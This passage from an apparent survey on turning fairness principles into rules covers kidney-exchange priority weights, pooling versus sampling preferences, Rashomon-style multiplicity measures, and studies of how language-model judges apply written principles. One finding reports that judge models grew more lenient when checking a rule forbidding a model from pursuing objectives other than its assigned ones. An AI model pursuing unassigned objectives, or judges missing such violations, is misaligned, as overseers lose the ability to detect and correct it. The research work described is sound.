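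To convert these choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. It gives each type of patient $i$ a score $p_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The table lists the patients by score. It also shows a second set of weights, which keeps the same order but spaces the types evenly.

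| Rank | Patient | Share of comparisons won | Bradley–Terry weight | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, light drinker, no cancer | 94% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 30, light drinker, cancer | 77% | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 63% | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 70, light drinker, no cancer | 56% | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44% | 0.036 | 0.996 |
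| 6 | 70, light drinker, cancer | 36% | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 7 | 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 24% | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 8 | 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6% | 0.003 | 0.993 |

Under the model, people choose the first of the top two types about 81 percent of the time, since $1/(1 + 0.236)$ is about 0.81. The scores measure how consistently people prefer one patient to another. Freedman and colleagues point out that they don't show that saving the first patient is more than four times as important as saving the second.

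### Using the weights to break ties

The survey never asked anyone to choose between saving one patient and saving two, so Freedman and colleagues thought it wrong to let the weights reduce the number of transplants. Their software first finds the largest number of patients that any matching can serve, then picks the matching with the highest total weight among those that serve that many. For example, if one pair could swap with either of two others, one of those two must wait, and the weights determine which. Without weights, the choice depends on arbitrary details of the software.

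The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the weights and 20 times without. Both versions matched about 62 percent of pairs. Without the weights, every type of patient had about the same chance of a match. With them, the three highest-ranked types got matches more often and the three lowest-ranked types less often. Patients of the first type got a match nearly twice as often as those of the eighth.

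Almost all of this effect fell on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Type O patients can receive kidneys only from type O donors, and AB donors can give only to AB patients. Other pairs found a match at similarly high rates whatever their weight. Public judgements about age and drinking therefore mattered mostly for people already disadvantaged by blood type.

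### Why the size of the weights hardly mattered

Freedman and colleagues also ran the simulation with the evenly spaced weights and with other weights that kept the same order. Each type's share of matches hardly changed, and they conclude that the order of the types matters much more than the size of the weights. This is one of the few direct comparisons of different encodings of the same judgements, and it suggests that at least one of the specifier's choices, the size of the weights, is fairly harmless.

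But the two sets of weights can conflict. Suppose two matchings are identical except that one serves patients ranked 1 and 8 and the other serves patients ranked 2 and 3. The first matching scores higher under the Bradley–Terry weights, by 1.003 to 0.339, but the second scores higher under the evenly spaced weights, by 1.997 to 1.993. Such conflicts may have been rare in the simulation or cancelled out over five years. The researchers compared each type's share of matches, which can stay the same even if different individuals get the kidneys. To measure ambiguity, they would have had to run both sets of weights on the same pool of patients and count those whose outcome changed.

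The result also depends on using the weights only to break ties. Many exchanges instead maximize the total weight. With the Bradley–Terry weights, one patient of the first type would then outweigh seven patients, one of each other type, whose weights add up to 0.483, so the software could give up several transplants to secure that one. With the evenly spaced weights, any two patients would outweigh any one. The size of the weights could then strongly affect which transplants the software chooses, even with the same survey answers and the same order of types.

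Few people would defend sacrificing seven patients for one, but it is easier to defend accepting slightly fewer transplants if the recipients are likely to live much longer. The survey had no question on whether the public would accept this milder trade-off.

### Pooling the answers or sampling from them

The Bradley–Terry scores combine all respondents into one ranking, so a patient of the first type wins every tie against a patient of the second, even though a substantial minority of respondents would have chosen the second. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) uses the same survey answers to build a rule that accounts for this minority.

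The method estimates how the importance people give to age, drinking and cancer varies across the population, assuming a normal distribution. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the software draws one set of preferences at random from this distribution and uses it to score every patient who could receive that pair's donor kidney. It does not ask donors for their own preferences. As before, the scores only break ties between matchings of the largest possible size.

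In 50 simulated runs of five years, this rule also matched about 62 percent of patients. Higher-ranked types were still matched more often than lower-ranked ones, but the gap was smaller than with the pooled scores, which almost always matched patients of the first type. Sampling therefore changed the chances of whole groups of patients, which the evenly spaced weights had not done.

Freedman argues that sampling also represents the public better, based on the average rank of the patients who received a kidney (1 is the most preferred of the eight types and 8 the least). The median across runs was 3.24 for sampling, 3.66 for the pooled scores and 4.06 for no weights. However, the ranks come from the same randomly drawn preferences that the sampling rule is designed to satisfy and the pooled rule never uses. Sampling should therefore do better on this measure even if the public had no reason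 to prefer it.

Pooling and sampling are both defensible, and the choice depends on whether one thinks policy should follow the prevailing view or sometimes let minority views prevail. The respondents gave their views on patients, but not on how to combine those views with other people's.

### The choices between a judgement and a rule

The table lists the main decisions made in turning the respondents' judgements into the final rule, with an alternative for each. Its last column refers only to the two kidney studies.

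| Decision | What the researchers did | An alternative | Did they compare the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | Online workers | Patients, donors and doctors | No |
| Which attributes to use | The three most popular | Every attribute with more support than opposition | No |
| How to describe patients | Two values per attribute | Several values, or a continuous scale | No |
| How to combine respondents | One pooled set of scores | Sampling from a range of preferences | Yes |
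| How to space the weights | Bradley–Terry scores | Even spacing in the same order | Yes |
| When to use the weights | Only to break ties | Also to trade off against the number of transplants | No |

Freedman and colleagues say that a real exchange should consult patients, donors and medical staff, and that it would need more than two values for age. They expect that, even with such changes, priorities would mainly affect pairs with hard-to-match blood types. This seems plausible because the effect depends on a shortage of compatible donors, but it does not show which of those pairs would gain.

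The survey compared only patients aged 30 and 70, for example, so it provides no weight for a patient of 50. One specifier might lower the weight steadily with each year of age, while another might treat everyone under 65 alike. Both rules would agree equally well with the survey's answers, but they would give a patient of 50 different weights relative to a patient of 30.

The answers also do not show why people preferred younger patients. Some may have thought that a 30-year-old would get more years out of the kidney, and others that a 70-year-old had already had a fair share of life. Both reasons favour the younger patient when nothing else differs. But if the younger patient has a disease that will soon be fatal, a rule based on future years would favour the older patient, while a rule based on years already lived would still favour the younger.

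## Written principles applied by human raters and language models

An institution can also leave its principles in words and have someone apply them case by case, as a judge applies a statute. Developers of language models do this on a large scale. They show a rater two responses to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more responses like the chosen ones. The rater may be a person or another model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, developers write a list of principles, and a model judges which response better fits a principle drawn at random from the list.

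Raters here choose between two texts rather than allocating a kidney or a place on a programme. Two raters can still apply the same list of principles in good faith and choose differently. Nobody has fixed the weights in advance, so each rater does part of the specifier's work by deciding how much each principle counts.

### Conflicting principles and rival readings

In a conversation from one of Anthropic's datasets, a user with no work experience wants to invent some to get a job as a lawyer. One response offers to help fix the résumé, which better fits the principle "be helpful". The other asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims, which better fits "prioritize the common good". Two raters could agree about what each principle requires and still disagree about which should win. Ranking the two principles would settle that disagreement in a way that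 defining helpfulness more precisely would not.

In other cases, raters disagree about what a single principle or term means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Ranking principles does not help answer that question. One judge asked a language model for the word's ordinary meaning, and the paper objects that the model's single answer sidelines the competing readings in dispute.

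Some principles create both problems. The principle in the example of six applicants, "Help those in need, but count what the help achieves", combines two considerations. The sum and the product weigh them differently, while the need ranking relies on an unusual reading of the principle's second half.

### Measuring what raters do with a list of principles

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) study conflicts between principles. They call raters' latitude in deciding which response is better "alignment discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges. For each principle $c$, they first determine which of two responses fits it better, ignoring all other principles. Let $v_c$ be 1 if the first response fits better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if there is no clear difference.

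A pair of responses is in consensus if at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other. It is in conflict if two principles favour different responses. If no principle favours either response (every $v_c$ is 0), the pair is in indifference, and the rater cannot use the list to choose between them.

Let $r$ be the rater's own choice, coded in the same way. The product $r\,v_c$ is 1 if the rater and the principle favour the same response and −1 if they favour different ones. Arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs in which the rater chooses the response that the principles count against:

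$$\text{arbitrariness} = \Pr\left(r\,v_c = -1 \text{ for some } c \;\middle|\; \text{consensus},\ r \ne 0\right)$$

Principle supremacy measures how often principle $c$ wins when it conflicts with principle $d$:

$$\text{supremacy}(c, d) = \Pr\left(r\,v_c = 1 \;\middle|\; v_c\,v_d = -1,\ r \ne 0\right)$$

If "be helpful" and "avoid harm" conflict in ten pairs and the rater chooses the helpful response in three, the supremacy of helpfulness over harm avoidance is 0.3. Buyl and colleagues fit a priority weight $w_c$ to each principle $c$ so that $1/(1 + e^{-(w_c - w_d)})$ comes as close as possible to the observed supremacies. Freedman and colleagues fitted the same model, the Bradley–Terry model, to choices between kidney patients.

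Each rater's weights rank the principles. The discrepancy between two raters (a different measure from the discrepancy between models) is the share of pairs of principles that they rank in opposite orders. It is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for reversed rankings and about one half for two random rankings.

### Twenty-one principles and two datasets

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to 2,354 response pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither dataset has a complete list of the principles behind its labels, so the researchers used the 21 starting statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a language model. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to classify which response in each pair fitted each principle better, with the option of choosing neither. They ran each comparison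 with the responses in both orders and discarded the few cases in which the order changed the result.

The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In the rest, they agreed or favored neither side, and each principle alone made no difference in more than half of the pairs. Suppose an encoding ranks the 21 principles and lets the highest-ranked relevant one decide. If every ranking were defensible, the consensus pairs would have the same outcome under all of them, and the ambiguity, meaning the share of pairs whose outcome depends on the ranking, would be 15 to 20 percent.

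The table shows how often each rater went against a consensus and how far its ranking of principles differed from the ranking implied by the human labels. A reward model scores responses. Developers train it on human choices, then use its scores to train a language model.

| Rater | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy from humans, HH | Discrepancy from humans, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
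| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B language model, trained with reward models | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

In the HH data, human raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, as one would expect in data about avoiding harm. No principle won every conflict. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that the human rater makes full use of the available discretion, but this rater is a pool of many people. A principle might win 70 percent of its conflicts because every rater wavers, or because 70 percent of raters always put it first and 30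 percent never do.

The reward model learned the human priorities fairly well, but the language model did not. The language model's discrepancy in the HH data was 69 percent before training with the reward models and 71 percent afterwards. Buyl and colleagues conclude that such training may not be enough to pass human priorities on to a language model. The way they questioned the models may explain some of this result. After training, the choices of Mistral-7B, another small language model, contradicted the consensus in 9 percent of HH pairs and 60 percent of PKU pairs, a difference that is hard to explain by its priorities alone.

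### Who decides what the consensus is

GPT-4o also supplied the verdicts that make up the consensus, so its arbitrariness of less than 1 percent shows only that its choice of the better response overall rarely contradicts its own verdicts on the separate principles. The figure would be just as low if GPT-4o misread a principle the same way both times. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Their discrepancy figures also show that a model can agree with the consensus without sharing human priorities, since GPT-4o differed from the human raters about as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

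The human figures depend on the same standard. A rater who reads a principle differently from GPT-4o counts as arbitrary, and a consensus can rest on one principle when the other 20 favour neither response. In one HH example, a user remarks that some people will always be rich and others poor. GPT-4o found that five principles favoured a response about inequality of opportunity, and only "avoid professional advice" favoured a response that asks the user a question. If those five principles had favoured neither, a rater who chose the response about inequality would have gone against a "consensus" based only on professional advice, which has little to do with the conversation.

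The raters had not been working from these 21 principles either, since Anthropic largely let them use their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a single choice between two responses can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons, so a rater who goes against a consensus may have a reason that is not on the list. The 28.9 percent is good evidence that these principles do not fully describe how people chose, but much weaker evidence that people chose carelessly. Repeating the test with a different judge applying each principle, preferably a panel of people, would show how much of the figure is due to GPT-4o's judgments.

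*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) also objects to the word "arbitrary". It draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that a general principle rarely determines its own application. Someone has to decide which facts matter, how broadly to read the principle and how much weight to give it. Razeghi would describe departures from a consensus as misreading or ignoring the text instead of calling them arbitrary. A misreading is an error that a more careful reader could correct, so it does not belong in the defensible set.

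Razeghi's paper describes arbitrariness as disagreement between annotators, although Buyl and colleagues' measure compares the choice recorded for each pair with the consensus. More seriously, Razeghi's main argument also applies to the consensus. If every principle needs interpretation, GPT-4o's verdicts are interpretations too, and a rater who departs from them may have a different but reasonable reading. Buyl and colleagues concede that even deciding whether a response "rejects cruelty" can require discretion. Some departures are surely misreadings, but the recorded choice doesn't show which are misreadings and which are rival readings, unlisted reasons or slips. Razeghi recommends recording why one principle overrode another, which would help tell some of these apart.

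Razeghi also objects that audits using fixed pairs of responses can leave out what a model would do in use, such as asking a clarifying question, refusing, or giving a cautious partial answer. If neither response in a pair does what the model would have done, its choice between them is a poor guide to how it handles the conflict. The more the model's own responses differ from those in the dataset, the further the audit's results can be from its behaviour in use.

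### Five judges and one rule

A study by He and colleagues tested how language models interpret individual rules, so the models never had to rank one rule against another. The researchers turned principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude into 56 rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five openly available language models from 2024 and 2025 then judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule.

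They measure disagreement by entropy. If $P(y)$ is the share of judges who give verdict $y$ on a conversation, then

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_{y} P(y) \log_2 P(y)$$

Entropy, unlike self-consistency, rises with disagreement. With five judges and yes-or-no verdicts, it is 0 if all agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two.

The judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. They disagreed in 94 percent of conversations about a rule that responses must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, and in 24 percent about a rule against torture and cruelty.

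He and colleagues then took the five rules with the highest entropy and gave all the judges the same instruction for interpreting them. They tried 12 instructions, most adapted from canons of statutory interpretation, the rules of thumb American courts use to read laws. One instruction, for example, was to follow the rule's literal wording, and another was to follow its purpose. The table shows average entropy without an instruction and with whichever instruction reduced it most.

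| Rule | No instruction | Best instruction | What the best instruction tells the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | Treat anything missing from a list as excluded |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | Give every word a meaning of its own |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | Treat anything missing from a list as excluded |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | Follow the purpose, or make all parts compatible |
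| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | Make all parts of the rule compatible |

The best instruction removed between a quarter and a third of the disagreement, but no single instruction worked best for every rule. Telling judges to follow the rule's purpose helped most with the rule about assumptions about the user, but slightly increased disagreement on the rule about human control. For the rule about humanity's benefit, 11 of the 12 instructions increased disagreement on conversations where the judges had agreed by more, on average, than they reduced it on the others. Entropy still fell overall because the judges had so rarely agreed initially.

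When the literal and purposive readings led to opposite verdicts, all five models tended towards the purposive one by default, though not for every rule. A developer who leaves out the instruction therefore still gets one reading more often than the other, and which one depends on the model and the rule.

### Rewriting the rule

The other approach was to change the wording. He and colleagues had a small language model propose new versions of five rules, and trained it with a score that gave 80 percent of the weight to agreement and 20 percent to staying close to the original text. To measure agreement, they used one larger model as the judge and gave it each of the 12 instructions in turn to simulate 12 readers. They also tried a simpler method that used only prompts. The table shows the best versions, tested on 5,000 new conversations.

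| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
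| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These reductions are large, but the first rule shows that rewriting can achieve them by changing what a rule requires. The original rule imposes a duty to oppose torture. A pancake recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so it breaks the rule on a literal reading, though a reader who considers the rule's purpose would let it pass. The new version only bans promoting torture, so every reader can agree that the recipe complies.

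Seven people checked whether the rewritten rules had kept their meaning, and most thought that the versions in the table had. The torture rule averaged only 0.43 on a scale from −1 (significantly changed) to 1 (mostly preserved). The prompt-only method failed this check for four of the five rules. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include an original "song or rhyme" that promotes safe behaviour. Readers might well agree about whether a response contains a song, but hardly anyone would defend that requirement as a reading of the original rule. Instructions and rewriting both narrow the defensible set, but low entropy does not show that the remaining interpretations are the right ones.

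It is also unclear whether one model given 12 different instructions can stand in for different readers. The rule about equality divided the five models more than any other rule, yet it was among the most stable when a single model applied the different instructions, with an entropy of only 0.03. Perhaps some models treat silence about equality as a failure to recognize it and others do not, whatever canon they are told to follow. He and colleagues tested the rewritten rules only with the single model and left panels of several judges to future work, so five different models might still disagree about the new wording.

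### Judging a rule alone or among others

The models in both studies are now at least a year old, and neither study appears to have been repeated with 2026 models. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.2, but as a baseline for rating how ambiguous a policy's wording is. The closest newer test is in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), by Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier statutory study. They tested whether a model reads a rule the same way when other rules surround it.

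Six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged 500 conversations against a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's specification for its models. Each model judged every conversation twice, once with a separate question for each rule and once with all the rules in view. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the response called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when it was given all 57 rules.

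The rate of violations differed significantly between the two settings for 65 to 79 percent of the rules, depending on the model. It was almost always lower when the model was given the full set. Many of the largest shifts concerned style, such as being concise, but all six models were also more lenient about a safety-critical rule that forbids a model from pursuing objectives other than its assigned ones.

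Breaking one rule means breaking the set, so Liao and colleagues call a model inconsistent if its verdict on the whole set differs from the one its separate verdicts imply. Models were inconsistent in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations with two rules and in 40 to 80 percent with all 57. Some of this increase could occur because more questions give more chances for error. If a model wrongly reported a violation in 2 percent of separate questions, and these errors were independent, 57 questions would produce at least one false report in about 68 percent of conversations. This does not explain the results for individual rules, which compare the same rule in the two settings.

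The finding is also relevant to the earlier test of conflicts between principles, in which GPT-4o assessed each principle separately. If its assessments also change when it sees several principles together, some pairs might move between consensus, conflict and indifference. The newer study measured judgments about violations rather than comparisons of two responses, so its results cannot be used to estimate how many pairs would move.

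Greater leniency can be correct. Lawyers read a statute as a whole, and the surrounding rules can properly narrow what one rule means. But courts usually have to explain such a reading. When a model is given "be helpful" alongside a ban on regulated advice, it may apply the ban less strictly and report no violation. The verdict then does not show that the two principles conflicted or that the model favored helpfulness.

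## Whether the measures of multiplicity work for fairness rules

Ambiguity, discrepancy and self-consistency are as easy to calculate for NICE's two severity formulas as for recidivism scores, but their interpretation depends on why each member is in the set. Predictive models are included because their loss is low enough, whereas fairness rules need a different criterion, which depends on whether the specifier fitted the rule to people's judgements or derived it from a principle stated in words.

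### What a tolerance stands for

The tolerance on loss reflects uncertainty about which model is best, so more data can narrow it. Hsu and du Pin Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, suggest basing the tolerance on a confidence interval around the smallest measured loss. The interval usually narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of test cases. An error rate of 30 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points if developers measure it on 1,000 people, and about 0.14 points on 100,000. With the larger sample, they can rule out models they previously had to treat as equally good. Hsu and du Pin Calmon think developers would be justified in using a single best model if they could identify it.

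A larger sample does not shrink a defensible set in this way, because records of past applicants cannot show whether the need ranking belongs in it. A defensible set can also be empty, if no rule the agency could run adequately reflects its principle, whereas a Rashomon set measured from the best model always contains at least that model, however poor it is.

Some researchers doubted that even models with different targets belong in one set, since predicting a different outcome is a different task. Watson-Daniels and colleagues, who studied hospital targets, reply that the models share the task of allocating places and are alternatives if they are similarly helpful for that task. By the same reasoning, the encodings of one principle would belong in one set. But developers can compare two models of the same outcome by their loss, whereas someone has to judge whether two encodings are similarly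 faithful to the principle.

### Testing a rule on judgements it was not fitted to

If a specifier builds a rule from survey answers, agreement with held-out answers can replace loss. Freedman and colleagues could have fitted their kidney weights to 231 of the 289 respondents and tested them on the other 58. Any weights that predicted those answers nearly as well as the best weights did would then belong to the set of competing rules. Holding out all of a respondent's answers is safer than holding out scattered ones, because one person's 28 answers tend to reflect the same views.

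The specifier still has to choose a loss. If the loss is the share of choices that the weights get wrong, the Bradley–Terry weights and the evenly spaced weights have the same loss, because they rank the eight types of patient in the same order. If the loss depends on predicted probabilities, the two are far apart. The Bradley–Terry weights imply that people choose the first type over the eighth 99.7 percent of the time, while the evenly spaced weights, put into the same formula, imply 50.2 percent. An exchange that uses weights only to break ties needs little more than the order of the types, so the share of wrong choices would be the more relevant loss.

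The income experiments show how such a test could narrow the set. In the practice exercise with four income distributions, a rule that selects Z matches 36 percent of the 61 groups' floors, and a rule that selects W matches 8 percent. The gaps between Z, X and Y are no larger than about one standard error, but the gap between Z and W is more than three standard errors. A tolerance based on this uncertainty would exclude only the rules that select W. The groups had not set their floors with this exercise in mind, so the result is only an illustration.

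Economists already compare models of what people value by their fit to choices. *Theory as data compression* (2026) does this with an experiment in which 96 people chose whether to cooperate or defect in a two-person game. It scores the models by how much they compress the data, which accounts for both fit and complexity. Specifiers would also need to account for complexity, since a rule with enough adjustable weights can match almost any set of answers. The paper also finds that the number of parameters can be a poor measure of complexity. However, its scores do not test the models on held-out data, and people who play for money are not giving an impartial view of what is fair.

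Agreement with held-out answers shows that a rule reflects the judgments of the people who gave them, but it does not show how to decide cases the survey left out, such as the kidney patient aged 50.

### Arguing a rule into the set

A principle known only in words comes with no correct answers to hold out for testing an encoding. Specifiers can still organize the argument by stating admission tests, which are general conditions that any faithful encoding must meet. The table applies four possible tests to five candidate encodings, using the example of the six applicants for three places. The candidates are the original four (the sum, the product, the need ranking and the need threshold) and a ranking by benefit alone.

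| Admission test | Encodings that pass | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| More need or more benefit never counts against an applicant | All five | 6/6 |
| As above, and need can affect the ranking | All except the benefit ranking | 4/6 |
| As above, and benefit can also affect the ranking | Sum, product, need threshold | 2/6 |
| More need and more benefit always raise an applicant's score | Sum, product | 0 |

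None of these tests is absurd. The strictest one excludes the need threshold because, under the threshold, a need score of 10 counts for no more than a score of 5. Someone who believes that everyone above a certain level of need has an equal claim would reject that test, and would therefore also reject the conclusion that nobody's outcome is in dispute.

The tests therefore make the disagreement easier to discuss, though they do not remove it. People can debate whether benefit should be able to affect the ranking without knowing that the answer decides whether applicant A has any chance of a place.

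### Extreme rules and repeated rules

Excluding the need ranking halves ambiguity, from 4/6 to 2/6, because no other encoding in the original set selects A or rejects D. Ambiguity and discrepancy are both worst-case measures, so a single extreme encoding can determine them. Anyone who reports them for fairness rules should therefore name the encoding that produces the figure, since readers may not find that encoding defensible.

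Dropping the product instead leaves ambiguity at 4/6, because the sum selects the same three people as the product. But it affects any measure that counts how many encodings favour someone. If the agency drew one of the four encodings at random, E would have a 1/2 chance of a place. Without the product, E's chance falls to 1/3 and C's rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the applicants and the principle are the same. This change does not show up in self-consistency. E's value is 1/3 in both cases, because an even split among four encodings and a two-to-one split among three happen to give the same result.

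Merging encodings that select the same people would not solve the problem. The sum and the product select the same people for three places but would give a fourth place to different people, so the agency would have to count them as one rule or two depending on its budget.

For models, the frequencies can come from the training procedure. Cooper and colleagues trained each model on a random subsample of the data, so a self-consistency of 90 percent describes what would happen if developers repeated that procedure. A committee's list of encodings doesn't come from such a procedure. Frequencies do have a clear meaning when the rules come from a random sample of people, such as raters drawn from a large pool. A result of 1/3 then estimates the share of people in the pool who would decide in someone's favour.

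Accuracy also no longer limits disagreement, because encodings have no error rates. The number of available places limits it instead. If every encoding selects $k$ of $n$ people, switching encodings changes at most $2k$ outcomes, so discrepancy cannot exceed $2k/n$. Singh and Castillo's lower bound on average self-consistency still holds if the share of people selected replaces the error rate, since the formula depends only on how often members of the set give each of the two answers.

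This second limit can make disagreement look small. Suppose three encodings each enrol 3 percent of patients, and no patient is enrolled by more than one. The encodings disagree completely about whom to enrol, but average self-consistency is still 94 percent because all three reject the same 91 percent of patients. When places are scarce, the share of selected people who would keep their places under another encoding is more informative.

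### Rashomon Capacity

Ambiguity and self-consistency use final decisions, so they treat a risk estimate that moves from 49 to 51 percent like one that moves from 10 to 85 percent if both cross the threshold. Hsu and du Pin Calmon proposed Rashomon Capacity to measure how far the predictions themselves spread. Let $m(i)$ now be the list of probabilities that member $m$ assigns to the possible outcomes for person $i$. Then

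$$\text{capacity}(i) = 2^{C(i)}, \qquad C(i) = \sup_{P}\ \inf_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(m(i)\,\|\,q\big)$$

Here $P$ gives each member a weight, and $q$ is a compromise prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures, in bits, how far a member's prediction is from the compromise. For given weights, the infimum is the smallest average divergence over all possible compromises. The supremum is the largest value this smallest average can take as the weights vary. Raising 2 to the power of the supremum gives a number between 1, when all members agree exactly, and the number of possible outcomes.

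Hsu and du Pin Calmon compare two sets of models that predict the same person's risk. The first set has three models, which predict 45, 50 and 60 percent, and the second has two, which predict 10 and 85 percent. The capacity is about 1.01 for the first set and 1.37 for the second, so a larger set can have a lower capacity. Hsu and du Pin Calmon acknowledge that the capacity can look small even when models disagree considerably, as it does for the second set.

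Rashomon Capacity also works on yes-or-no decisions, with yes treated as a probability of 1 and no as a probability of 0. If one member outputs yes and another outputs no, the worst-case weights are one half each, the compromise is 50 percent, and both members are one bit away from it. The capacity is therefore 2. If all members give the same output, it is 1.

For yes-or-no rules, capacity therefore adds no information beyond ambiguity. One of the four encodings selects applicant A and two select C, but both applicants have a capacity of 2. Ambiguity is the share of people with a capacity above 1. Repeating an encoding doesn't change anyone's capacity, because the weights are calculated as part of the formula, but adding one extreme encoding can raise someone's capacity from 1 to 2.

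The measure is more useful when there are more than two outcomes. The severely ill children in the NICE example get a weight of 1.7 under one formula and 1 under the other, so the capacity is 2. If a third formula gave them 1.2, the capacity would be 3. The measure also works for rules that include a lottery. If one rule guarantees someone a place and another gives them a 50% chance, the capacity is 1.25.

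Specifiers should not convert points into probabilities. B scores 14 out of a possible 20 under the sum and 48 out of 100 under the product. Treating these scores as probabilities of 70 and 48 percent would suggest that the encodings disagree about B, but both rank B first, and the difference comes entirely from the scales.

Ranks are a safer basis for comparison. For risk scores, Watson-Daniels and colleagues define a "viable prediction range", which runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any competing model assigns to a person. They let users decide how large a change counts as a conflict, since a 5-point difference may matter in some settings but not others. For encodings, the equivalent is the range of a person's ranks. A ranges from first to last, while B is always first or second. If three places are available, moving from first to second doesn't affect whether a person gets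 one, but moving from third to fourth does.

Hsu and du Pin Calmon also prove that capturing the whole spread for each person never takes more members than there are possible outcomes, so two are enough for a yes-or-no decision. In one of their experiments on the COMPAS data, ten models reproduced most of the variation among 163. Similarly, the sum and the need ranking disagree about A, C, D and E, so this pair alone accounts for all the ambiguity among the four encodings. An agency could show the public those two rules and explain who gains and who loses under each.

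### Families of rules that can be searched

Marx and colleagues could search all linear classifiers, including those nobody had trained, because linear classifiers form a mathematical family. Some fairness rules also form one, such as the rankings of a fixed set of principles. There are about $5 \times 10^{19}$ ways to rank the 21 principles that Buyl and colleagues used, but we can calculate the ambiguity without listing them, because it equals the share of response pairs on which the principles conflict.

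*Fair Allocation Without Trade* (Gutman and Nisan, 2012) studies a family of rules for sharing computing resources. Each job needs resources in fixed proportions, so extra memory is useless without matching processors. The rules measure how much each job receives by a norm, a formula that combines its shares of the resources into one number. The $L_1$ norm adds up the shares, the $L_2$ norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the $L_\infty$ norm takes the largest. Every rule then makes the smallest of the jobs' numbers as large as possible, following Rawls.

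To apply a rule, one raises every job's measured amount at the same rate until a resource runs out. Jobs that need that resource get no further increase, and the others continue until a resource they need runs out.

Suppose job A needs equal shares of the processors and the memory, while job B needs only processors. If A gets a share $a$ of both and B gets a share $b$ of the processors, the $L_p$ norm measures A's amount as $2^{1/p}a$ and B's as $b$. Setting these equal and using up the processors, so that $a + b = 1$, gives

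$$a = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{1/p}}$$

A gets 1/3 of the processors under $L_1$, about 0.41 under $L_2$ and 1/2 under $L_\infty$. For every value of $p$ from 1 upwards, A's share lies between 1/3 and 1/2. Gutman and Nisan write that it is hard to say which norm is fairer and that each may be appropriate in some cases. One can object that $L_1$ gives A too little of any single resource, or that $L_\infty$ gives A too much in total.

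These limits depend on what the family includes. Gutman and Nisan say that the measure does not have to be a norm, as long as it is continuous and rises with the amount received. A specifier could therefore weight memory much more heavily than processors, which could reduce A's share almost to zero. A's share could still never exceed one half, because with equal shares of the processors, A would receive as many processors as B and memory as well.

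Searching the family also misses rules outside it. Dolev and colleagues proposed a rival notion of fairness, under which a job has a justified complaint if it gets less than its entitled share of every resource that has run out. With equal entitlements, A could complain about any share below one half, so only the $L_\infty$ allocation meets this standard in this example. Gutman and Nisan give another example in which the allocations under all three norms fail to meet it. An exhaustive search can prove that no rule in a family would help someone, but it can't rule out a defensible rule outside the family that would. Marx and colleagues' results have the same limit, since a decision tree might change a person's prediction even if no competitive linear classifier does.

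### Running every combination of choices

Most encodings result from a series of choices, such as which attributes to use and where to put a cut-off, and do not form such a neat family. Psychologists developed multiverse analysis for a similar problem after many published findings failed to replicate. Researchers make many small choices when they prepare data, and a multiverse analysis repeats the study under every combination of reasonable options.

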